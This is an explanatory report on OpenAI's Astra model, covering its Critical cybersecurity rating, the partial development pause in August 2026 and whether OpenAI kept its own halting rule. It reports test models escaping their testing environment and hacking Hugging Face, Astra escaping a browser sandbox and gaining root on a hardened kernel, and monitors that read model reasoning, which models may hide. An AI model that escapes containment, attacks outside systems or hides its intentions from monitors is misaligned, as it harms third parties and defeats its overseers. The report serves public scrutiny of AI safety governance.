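# OpenAI's Astra: the model delayed over its cybersecurity capabilities

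## The delay and release of Astra, August to September 2026

Astra is an artificial intelligence model from OpenAI. In August 2026 the company slowed work on the model and delayed its release because tests suggested that Astra could break into well-defended computer systems with little or no human help. OpenAI first warned on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the top level in its own safety policy. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet that level. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

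### The Preparedness Framework

The term "Critical" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal document that sets out how the company measures dangerous capabilities in its models and what protections they require. It covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can identify a plausible path from the capability to severe harm and measure how far along it a model is. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

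Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm considerably easier. In cybersecurity, for example, it might automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target, removing one of the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks a criminal group can run. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, one "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan a release, because an insider, a thief or the model itself could do the damage before any customer had access. At this level, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

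A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but no human intervention, it can discover zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who maintain the software) and turn them into functional exploits (working code or methods that make a system do what it should not). It must be able to do this at all levels of severity and in many critical real-world systems that are hardened, meaning built and configured to resist attack. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. A single zero-day in one program would not satisfy the definition, and neither would automating a familiar attack. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many", so borderline cases require judgement.

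People inside the company make that judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results of automated tests, asks for deeper expert assessments where it wants more evidence, and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It then recommends safeguards, but it has no veto. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision on release and can act without the group's participation. A committee of the board of directors oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may give advice, but no outside body has a formal say in the rating.

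Under the framework, if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI also starts work on the corresponding safeguards before it formally determines the model's level. Astra was in this position for most of August.

The version of the Preparedness Framework in force that month was version 2, which OpenAI announced on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Press reports often date the framework to 2023, probably because OpenAI's statement on Astra mentioned that it was first published in December of that year. Its contents had changed since then. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, for instance, lists harmful persuasion among the areas the framework covers, but OpenAI removed persuasion in version 2.

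### From the first warning to release

OpenAI revealed Astra at the start of August, along with ten proofs of previously unsolved mathematical problems. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, wrote that the model had no release date and that its name was not final. According to the same report, Astra would probably be the first model to go through a review process that the Trump administration was planning, under which developers would submit models to the federal government before public release.

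At the time, OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of a July incident in which two models it was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed prototype, escaped their testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI. OpenAI said Astra was not one of the two models. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had deactivated the prototype, which it had never meant to release.

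OpenAI staff discussed this incident on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Michael Dalton, a member of the company's technical staff, said that OpenAI had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". According to the fuller account of the talk by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Dalton and his colleague Eric Wallace were explaining how OpenAI's agents had come to attack other companies, and the slowdown, with "numerous teams" dropping their other work, was a response to those attacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, which broke the Astra story on 7 August, includes Dalton's remark. It could easily be mistaken there for an early announcement of the Astra delay, but OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August.

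OpenAI published that conclusion the next day, a Friday, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming work over many steps. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company had decided that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI announced stricter security controls and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. It also said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

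OpenAI gave the news to Axios first. The Axios article adds to the company's post a statement from an unnamed White House official: "OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release." The administration had briefed selected companies that week on its planned review process, but much of it was still unsettled, including how long a review would take and who would carry it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on X that day that the model would become generally available and said that OpenAI needed a little longer to do this safely, "but hopefully not too long", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards over cyber risks* (Fiegerman, 2026).

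OpenAI published a second statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August. It was still tentative about Astra, citing "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the Critical threshold. Most of the statement dealt with OpenAI's research as a whole. The company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outcomes, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence on Astra as reasons for tightening its safeguards. It also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which suggests that version 2 was still in force.

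OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached this view after further evaluations, which included attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In plain language, OpenAI said that Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without "a person guiding each step", provided it has the right tools and access. This description paraphrases the zero-day condition. The post also restated the condition about whole attacks but did not say separately that Astra had met it. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient for release and promised to release Astra "soon". It declined to be more specific when reporters asked, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

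The wait lasted two days. On 3 September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, these were members of Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work. Paying ChatGPT users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would get access over the coming days, as would developers using OpenAI's API or Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The released version would help with tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws but would refuse more advanced cyber work.

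### What OpenAI said and what outlets reported

Until 1 September, OpenAI's public position was that Astra might be Critical, but several outlets reported this as a finding. Techlusive, in *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported on 8 August that, according to the company, Astra had reached the threshold, though the same article later quoted the "cannot rule out" wording. Muncaster (2026) made the same error in the opening sentence of *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, written for Infosecurity Magazine, and also quoted the hedge later in the article. TechSpot wrote that OpenAI had slowed the release because Astra "has" critical capabilities.

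On 18 August, Fortune (2026) used the phrase "the fact that Astra met the critical cybersecurity threshold" in a sentence attributed to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Only the end of the sentence, about models doing "quite unprecedented things in the real world", is in quotation marks. Pachocki may have spoken more freely than the company wrote, or the reporter may have reworded what he said. In its statement that day, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

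OpenAI later confirmed the rating, but that does not make the August reports accurate. The framework attaches duties to the Critical level, so it matters when the company reached its finding and what it believed before then. Help Net Security correctly reported that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical and was still evaluating it.

Some reports also overstated the scale of the pause. Park, writing for the site Forkast, said OpenAI had halted internal development of Astra altogether, "shelving a multi-billion dollar asset". An AI-generated summary on the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, likewise stated that the company had paused development of the model (OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026)). OpenAI had announced a pause only for activities that did not meet the new security controls. Reuters' *OpenAI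 flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* referred to a pause in "some internal development", and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted later in the month that the measures did not amount to a development freeze. However, Reuters described the expert assessments behind the warning as coming from outside the company, whereas OpenAI had written only of "expert assessments" and had said that testing by government agencies and safety organisations was still to come.

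OpenAI had never announced a release date for Astra, so there is no public schedule to measure the delay against. The release began 27 days after the warning, but that is not necessarily the length of the delay, since the model might not have been ready on 7 August anyway. OpenAI's post that day does not mention a delayed release, and Axios, despite its headline, wrote in the article that the timing was unclear and that any future release "could be delayed". The better evidence is the White House official's remark about plans to delay and Altman's remark that OpenAI needed longer. On 1 September, OpenAI said that over several weeks it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release". OpenAI therefore probably put back an internal plan, by an amount that only the company knows.

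Axios wrote on 7 August that OpenAI's delay of Astra "could be the first time" a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) still described it only as a possible "first public example". Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, stated without qualification that no AI lab had publicly done this before. Axios' caution is sensible, because companies do not announce every internal decision to wait, and because OpenAI's rival Anthropic had taken similar steps. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of models it could not adequately control, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable cyber model, in what one of its managers called a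 "deliberately more conservative" launch.

The claim that Astra is the first Critical model is better supported if it is limited to OpenAI's own scale. The company said that Astra was the first model "we are designating at this level". Axios, in its report on the rating, broadened this to the first time that "any model" had posed such a risk. OpenAI's rating cannot establish that, because the company had applied its framework only to its own models.

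## The evidence that Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra in August but published no results until September, when it released test scores and accounts of two attacks on real software.

### The August warning

In its statement of 7 August, OpenAI referred to "preliminary evaluations" and "expert assessments" but did not name any tests, scores, targets or experts, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. The claim was also fairly weak, because a company can truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" a capability whenever its tests have not yet shown that the model lacks it. This takes much less evidence than finding that the model has the capability.

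When OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September, it wrote that it had gathered more evidence and run more evaluations since the warning. It did not separate the new results from those it already had, so it is still unclear how strong the evidence was in early August.

### Benchmark results

Most of the published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes how each benchmark works.

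ExploitBench tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the problem. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if any of five attempts achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning that an attacker can run their own code inside the program. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. V8 had its usual protections, but attacking it alone is easier than attacking a complete browser.

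The perfect score is hard to interpret because of contamination. A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training data included the questions or answers, since the model can then recall a solution rather than work it out. Old software flaws are especially prone to this, because the patches are public and researchers often publish explanations of how an exploit works. In one clear example, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw catalogued in 2023, which Astra failed to exploit. Astra then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to achieve arbitrary code execution. OpenAI concluded that its ExploitBench results "may be artificially inflated".

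To get around the problem, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the period that Astra's training data covers. Astra's score fell to 39.0% on this version, according to the table OpenAI published at launch. OpenAI cautioned that some of the flaws may not allow arbitrary code execution, so a score of 100% may be impossible. While working on these tasks, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

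The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on these two tests and four others.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, with partial credit | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in applications, V8 and the Linux kernel, without partial credit | 42.4% | 30.3% |
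| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs function without seeing their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 software targets modelled on parts of OpenAI's own systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |

With OpenAI's corrections, Astra succeeded roughly three times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the recent V8 flaws. The scores in the launch table, 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, differ by a factor of seven. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Sol's score was an artifact of a limit of 300 turns per task, and that the model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. In an appendix added to the system card on 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's score to 31.5%.

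But contamination cannot account for all of Astra's lead. SRE-Bench uses privately developed programs, and all but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days, so few if any of the answers could have been in Astra's training data. Astra led by more on both of these tests than on ExploitBench.

OpenAI's rating of a later model also suggests that ExploitBench was not decisive. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released on 22 September, scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI still placed it below Critical. It scored only 5.5% on the recent V8 flaws and broke into one of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench. Astra differed most from the models rated High in how it handled unfamiliar flaws.

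Most customers use a more restricted version of Astra than the one these scores describe. OpenAI noted on 1 September that the Astra results it showed reflected access through Daybreak Blue, its less restricted route for defensive security work. In its launch post, OpenAI described the ExploitBench and ExploitGym runs as tests without production safeguards. This makes sense for a capability rating, because someone who stole the model or got past its safeguards would have its underlying capabilities, including those the default version refuses to use.

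### Attacks on a browser and an operating system

The evidence that most closely matches the Critical definition comes from what OpenAI calls expert-led assessments. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used program and standard research tools, and asked it to find unknown flaws and exploit them. Astra had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself, known as subagents. The experts could only supervise for safety and check the results, whereas in most research of this kind a human expert suggests where to look and steers the model away from dead ends.

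One target was a hardened browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, opening a single HTML file in the browser was enough to let the attack run commands on the computer.

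The other target was the kernel, or core, of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra developed an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This is known as local privilege escalation, and it requires an attacker to already have some access to the machine. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined multiple flaws in this exploit, but wrote in the system card that Astra had found several and used only one in the finished version.

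Two successes, though impressive, cannot establish how reliably Astra can repeat them. OpenAI wrote that its experts had supervised "several" such evaluations. It did not give the number of targets or attempts, so readers can't tell whether it tested Astra only on the browser and the kernel or reported the best results from a longer list. It also withheld the product names, detailed configurations and technical methods to protect systems that may not have been patched. That is a good reason, but outsiders can't reproduce the attacks without those details.

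Irregular, a company that tests the offensive cyber capabilities of AI models, explains its main test suite in *FrontierCyber*. The document says that finding flaws in real systems is strong evidence of capability but is not a benchmark, because the results depend on "system choice, timing, tooling, operator setup, and luck". It also warns that a flaw may be useless to an attacker. That concern applies less to OpenAI's tests, since Astra had to produce a working exploit each time.

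### What outside testers found

Irregular also tested Astra itself on its FrontierCyber suite, which uses ordinary commercial software and hardware. Irregular does not plant flaws in these products or lay out a route of attack in advance, according to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

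According to OpenAI's summary of Irregular's findings, Astra's successful attacks included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of them let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

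Irregular's finding about hardened targets seems to conflict with OpenAI's successful attacks on a hardened browser and kernel. The two companies may have given Astra different amounts of time and computing power. OpenAI let it work on the browser for a total of 41 hours, with dozens of subagents available. Irregular may also define "fully hardened" more strictly. Outsiders cannot determine which explanation is correct without the configurations that OpenAI withheld.

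Irregular ran two further suites. The first, CyScenarioBench, consists of ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%. The second suite has 22 smaller challenges that test individual skills, and Astra solved 20. Its success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% at evasion, which matters in a real attack because defenders may detect and stop the intruder.

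OpenAI promised in August that government agencies would test Astra's capabilities, but the cybersecurity assessment in the system card includes no results from a government body. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did test Astra before release, but its contributions to the card concern the model's behaviour and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. AISI's post of 28 September also concerns behaviour. It covers unsanctioned attacks in simulations where other AI models invented the responses of the systems under attack. A successful attack in such a simulation is weak evidence that Astra could break into a real system.

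Irregular therefore provides the main outside evidence on capability, although it was not fully independent because it worked with OpenAI on the tests. Its results support the claim of a large improvement more strongly than the claim about hardened systems.

### How well the evidence fits the definition

A model can qualify as Critical by developing zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems or by carrying out novel attacks from start to finish. OpenAI quotes both conditions in the system card and states that Astra meets the threshold, but does not say which condition it meets. The rest of the card points clearly to the first. OpenAI says it carried out the expert-led assessments to judge whether Astra could develop zero-day exploits against hardened targets by itself. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, also described Astra's abilities in those terms in a briefing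 to reporters on 1 September, according to Axios.

The evidence for some parts of this condition is strong. Astra found zero-days in several settings and turned them into functional exploits, including severe ones. It also worked with very little human help. The formal wording is "without human intervention", but in the browser test people noticed that the first build lacked protections and told Astra to try again on another. OpenAI's plain-language version, "without a person guiding each step", fits what happened better. I don't think this difference matters much, since the experts gave Astra no technical ideas.

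The word "many" is a bigger problem, because OpenAI has published successful attacks on only two hardened systems. Its launch post refers to "hardened browsers" and "hardened operating-systems" in the plural, but the system card gives results for only one of each. Irregular's zero-days cover more kinds of product, but they can't be added to the total if none of those targets was fully hardened. The targets in Sandbox Bench can't be added either, because OpenAI describes them as a first layer of defence, with containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines behind them.

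There is still a reasonable case for the rating. Browsers and operating-system kernels are among the most heavily defended software in common use, so a model that can break both within two days can probably break other hardened systems too. OpenAI also points out that its tests give only a lower bound on Astra's capabilities, because longer runs or better tools might reveal more. On the published evidence, Astra can develop zero-day exploits for some hardened systems, and OpenAI has extrapolated that it can do so for many. That extrapolation is defensible in a policy meant to trigger safeguards before harm occurs, but weaker as a statement of what the company has demonstrated.

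The condition about novel attacks has much less support. The browser exploit could be one part of such an attack, but OpenAI gave Astra a specific target and task rather than a broad goal. CyScenarioBench tests longer operations, but the published summary doesn't show that Astra's strategies were novel or that its targets were hardened.

Even a good result on AISI's attack simulations would not prove that Astra reached the Critical level. The simulated company networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos, completed one of these networks in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. Those results show sustained planning, but not against hardened targets.

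### Whether the warning was marketing

There is reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's warning because it could help the company commercially. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release without extra protections is also telling customers and investors that the model is exceptionally powerful. In August, OpenAI could get this benefit without publishing anything that might prove it wrong.

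OpenAI's product announcement gives the suspicion some support. It listed the perfect ExploitBench score near the top, next to Astra's results in mathematics. OpenAI mentioned only further down, in the section on cybersecurity, that exposure to old flaws might have inflated the score.

But a warning can be useful advertising and still be true, and marketing alone doesn't easily explain several things OpenAI did later. It published its methods and many of its scores. It also disclosed weaknesses in its case, including the example of contamination, the missing protections in the first browser build, and the fact that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

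OpenAI also says it promptly reported the browser and operating-system flaws to the affected maintainers. At launch it was still reporting the two zero-days from the V8 tests. The maintainers can check whether the flaws are real, so a false claim would risk exposure. The public cannot yet check these reports because OpenAI has not named the browser or the operating system. Security notices that credit Astra or OpenAI with specific flaws would allow a more independent check.

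## Whether the partial pause met OpenAI's rule on halting development

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives one instruction for a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI does not define a Critical standard or explain what counts as specifying one. It also does not say whether "further development" includes safety research or the training of successor models.

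In the first report on Astra, Axios said the framework required OpenAI's planned slowdown in development. But the rule calls for a halt, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work on the model. Whether that was enough depends on when the rule began to apply to Astra and what OpenAI had to do before work could continue.

### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI took four separate measures in July and August, which are easy to confuse.

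| Measure | What OpenAI stopped | When |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on research clusters | Frontier models running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, then lifted case by case |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) pause | RL training on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, exact dates unpublished |
| Astra pause | Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August |
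| Hold on the largest RL run | A large training run, apparently for a future version of Astra | Until 28 August |

The limits on research clusters came before the Astra warning and were unrelated to Astra's rating. OpenAI soon let models run code again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining work one item at a time.

OpenAI has given two explanations for the two-week RL pause. On 18 August, it presented the pause as part of a response to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it tied the pause only to the Hugging Face incident, and disclosed that the pause had covered some of Astra's own training. Both accounts can be true. But if the pause began soon after the July break-in, much of it came before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, so that part can't count as a response to that conclusion.

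Only the Astra pause was explicitly a response to the model's cyber capabilities, and it exempted any work that met the new requirements. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that some Astra training and evaluations met them. A "significant number" of other workloads remained paused until the company could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI never announced that all Astra training had stopped.

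It is unclear whether training on the largest run had begun before OpenAI put it on hold. OpenAI called it a "planned" run in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. Large-scale training had been running again for four days when OpenAI publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical, the rating that triggers the halting rule. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

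Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

### The controls OpenAI introduced

On 7 August, OpenAI announced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on tools and network access, and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy it. By 18 August it also required stronger sandboxes for any code written by a model. It designed the new network controls to stop an attacker who compromised one workload from reaching the internet or other internal networks.

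The biggest change was in monitoring. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its main RL runs, leaving some training and evaluations with tools unmonitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that these gaps included the model that escaped in July, which OpenAI was not monitoring because, according to Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

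Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems, which review the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company requires this monitoring for RL training and evaluations with tools in any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

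OpenAI said the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" overstates it, because the figure does not cover all the computing power that OpenAI uses for training. Forlini also notes a weakness in the method. Research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its actual goals. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

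These controls address the dangers that justify a halt during development, including theft of the model and unauthorised actions by the model. But on 18 August OpenAI was still implementing them.

### When the rule began to apply

OpenAI's best defence is that it had not yet rated Astra Critical in August. Under section 3.3 of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research before it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The wording "cannot rule out" fits that stage, when OpenAI does not require a halt. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and a selective pause fits that instruction well. On this view, OpenAI tightened its controls at once and stopped work that did not meet them, weeks before the halting rule applied.

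Those steps look less generous in light of Section 4.4, which requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level and for those OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The section arguably covered Astra by 7 August, so OpenAI probably had to strengthen its controls anyway. However, it does not require a halt for forecast models, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's defence.

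OpenAI's own past practice is a bigger difficulty. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had done so. In February 2026, for example, it treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level, according to the model's safety document, *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

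If OpenAI had handled Astra the same way, it would have treated the model as Critical from 7 August, and the halting rule would have applied. The framework did not require OpenAI to do so, but the comparison suggests that the company is more willing to assume, as a precaution, that a model has reached a threshold when that means adding safeguards than when it means halting development.

Waiting for a formal rating also weakens the rule's protection. When version 2 of the framework came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that development must pause before a model reaches Critical capabilities. Astra's public rating came 25 days after the public warning. If the rating was correct, staff were probably training and testing a Critical model for much of that time.

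### What OpenAI had to specify

If the rule did apply in August, whether the partial pause met it depends on the word "specified". In ordinary English, a company has specified a standard once it has written it down. The rest of the table supports this reading. For High models, OpenAI requires controls "meeting" the High standard, which suggests that its drafters would have used similar wording here if they had meant to require working controls. The cybersecurity rule also refers to "security controls standards", whereas the matching rules for biology and AI self-improvement refer only to "security controls". The extra word may be a drafting slip, but it also suggests that the rule means a written standard.

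Read alone, this would make the rule very weak, because OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard, which doesn't prevent theft until someone puts it into practice. Section 4.2 fixes most of this weakness by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. The most natural reading of the whole framework is therefore that development stops until OpenAI has written a Critical standard, and may then resume only under safeguards that work. OpenAI's policy of clearing Astra work item by item is consistent with the requirement for working safeguards.

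It is less clear that OpenAI had written the standard. Version 2 has an appendix on safeguards and security controls for High models but nothing equivalent for Critical ones. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. It did not call them a Critical standard, and it published only a summary of them. OpenAI came closer on 1 September, when it wrote that safeguards for Critical capabilities must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. But these are goals, and OpenAI did not say what test results would show that it had met them.

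If OpenAI had an adequate written standard on 7 August, it could have satisfied the literal rule almost immediately. If it finished the standard only when it restarted the large RL run on 28 August, some Astra training continued for up to three weeks while the rule, if it applied, called for a halt. OpenAI has not published enough to show which happened.

Section 4.3 of the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections. This cannot explain the continued work, because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any such adjustment and did not do so in its statements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September.

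### The 2023 rule

The original version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was clearer. Under it, the company scored each model's risk before and after taking steps to reduce that risk. OpenAI could continue developing a model only if the second score was High or lower, and could release it only if that score was Medium or lower. The limit on development also covered models that OpenAI forecast would reach the Critical level.

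OpenAI included an example that resembles Astra's case. In it, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI must then stop training and developing the model until mitigations "are in place" to keep the risk at High or below. A qualified outside auditor checks the result, if OpenAI can find one.

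This rule would still have allowed a partial pause, because OpenAI exempted work that made a model safer. OpenAI could continue work that made a model more capable only if it could reasonably assure itself that doing so was safe. On 7 August OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the rule did not yet apply, or that a written standard was enough.

The 2023 threshold was higher in one respect, though. A model qualified through zero-day exploits only if it could produce them "across all software projects", whereas version 2 requires them only for many hardened critical systems. OpenAI has not shown that Astra can produce them for all projects, so the stricter 2023 rule might never have applied to it. The alternative condition, about novel end-to-end attacks, was the same in both versions.

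OpenAI says in the change log for version 2 that it abandoned scores after mitigation because repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model was "flawed". A model that refuses during a test may still help a user who finds a way around its safeguards. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced safeguards "in place" with safeguards "specified", a change it left out of the log. Mowshowitz called the new approach to dangerous models a "rather large retreat", although he thought the two versions would treat High models much the same in practice.

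### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI wrote the halting rule, decided when it applied and judged its own compliance. Appendix B of the framework lets the chief executive accept any risk that remains after safeguards, and OpenAI changes the framework through the same internal process. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's leaders can decide whatever they want and rewrite the policy as they like, though he credited the company with being open about this.

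OpenAI has promised to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Those records should show when the group rated Astra and what standard it applied, but outsiders don't have them. OpenAI didn't mention the group in any of its three statements between 7 August and 1 September.

An earlier dispute concerned how OpenAI interprets its own framework. In February, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires for models rated High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods.

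The rule's wording offers some support to each side. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but not in the list of required safeguards beside it. It explained its narrower interpretation only in the safety document it released with the model, so outsiders couldn't challenge it before release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the requirement didn't look ambiguous to him.

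Calvin raised the halting rule in July, before the Astra warning. He asked whether OpenAI disputed that the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident was Critical, and whether it would have safeguards of a Critical standard before going further, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but he saw room for dispute because the definition covers exploits "of all severity levels" and might require something as serious as control of an operating system's kernel. OpenAI later reported that, on a hardened operating system, Astra had gone from an ordinary user account to root, which is the highest level of user access but not the same as control of the kernel.

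OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level, and later named Astra as the first model it had placed at that level. If Calvin and Johnston were right, OpenAI should have applied the halting rule to a different model in July, but their argument does not show whether OpenAI broke the rule with Astra.

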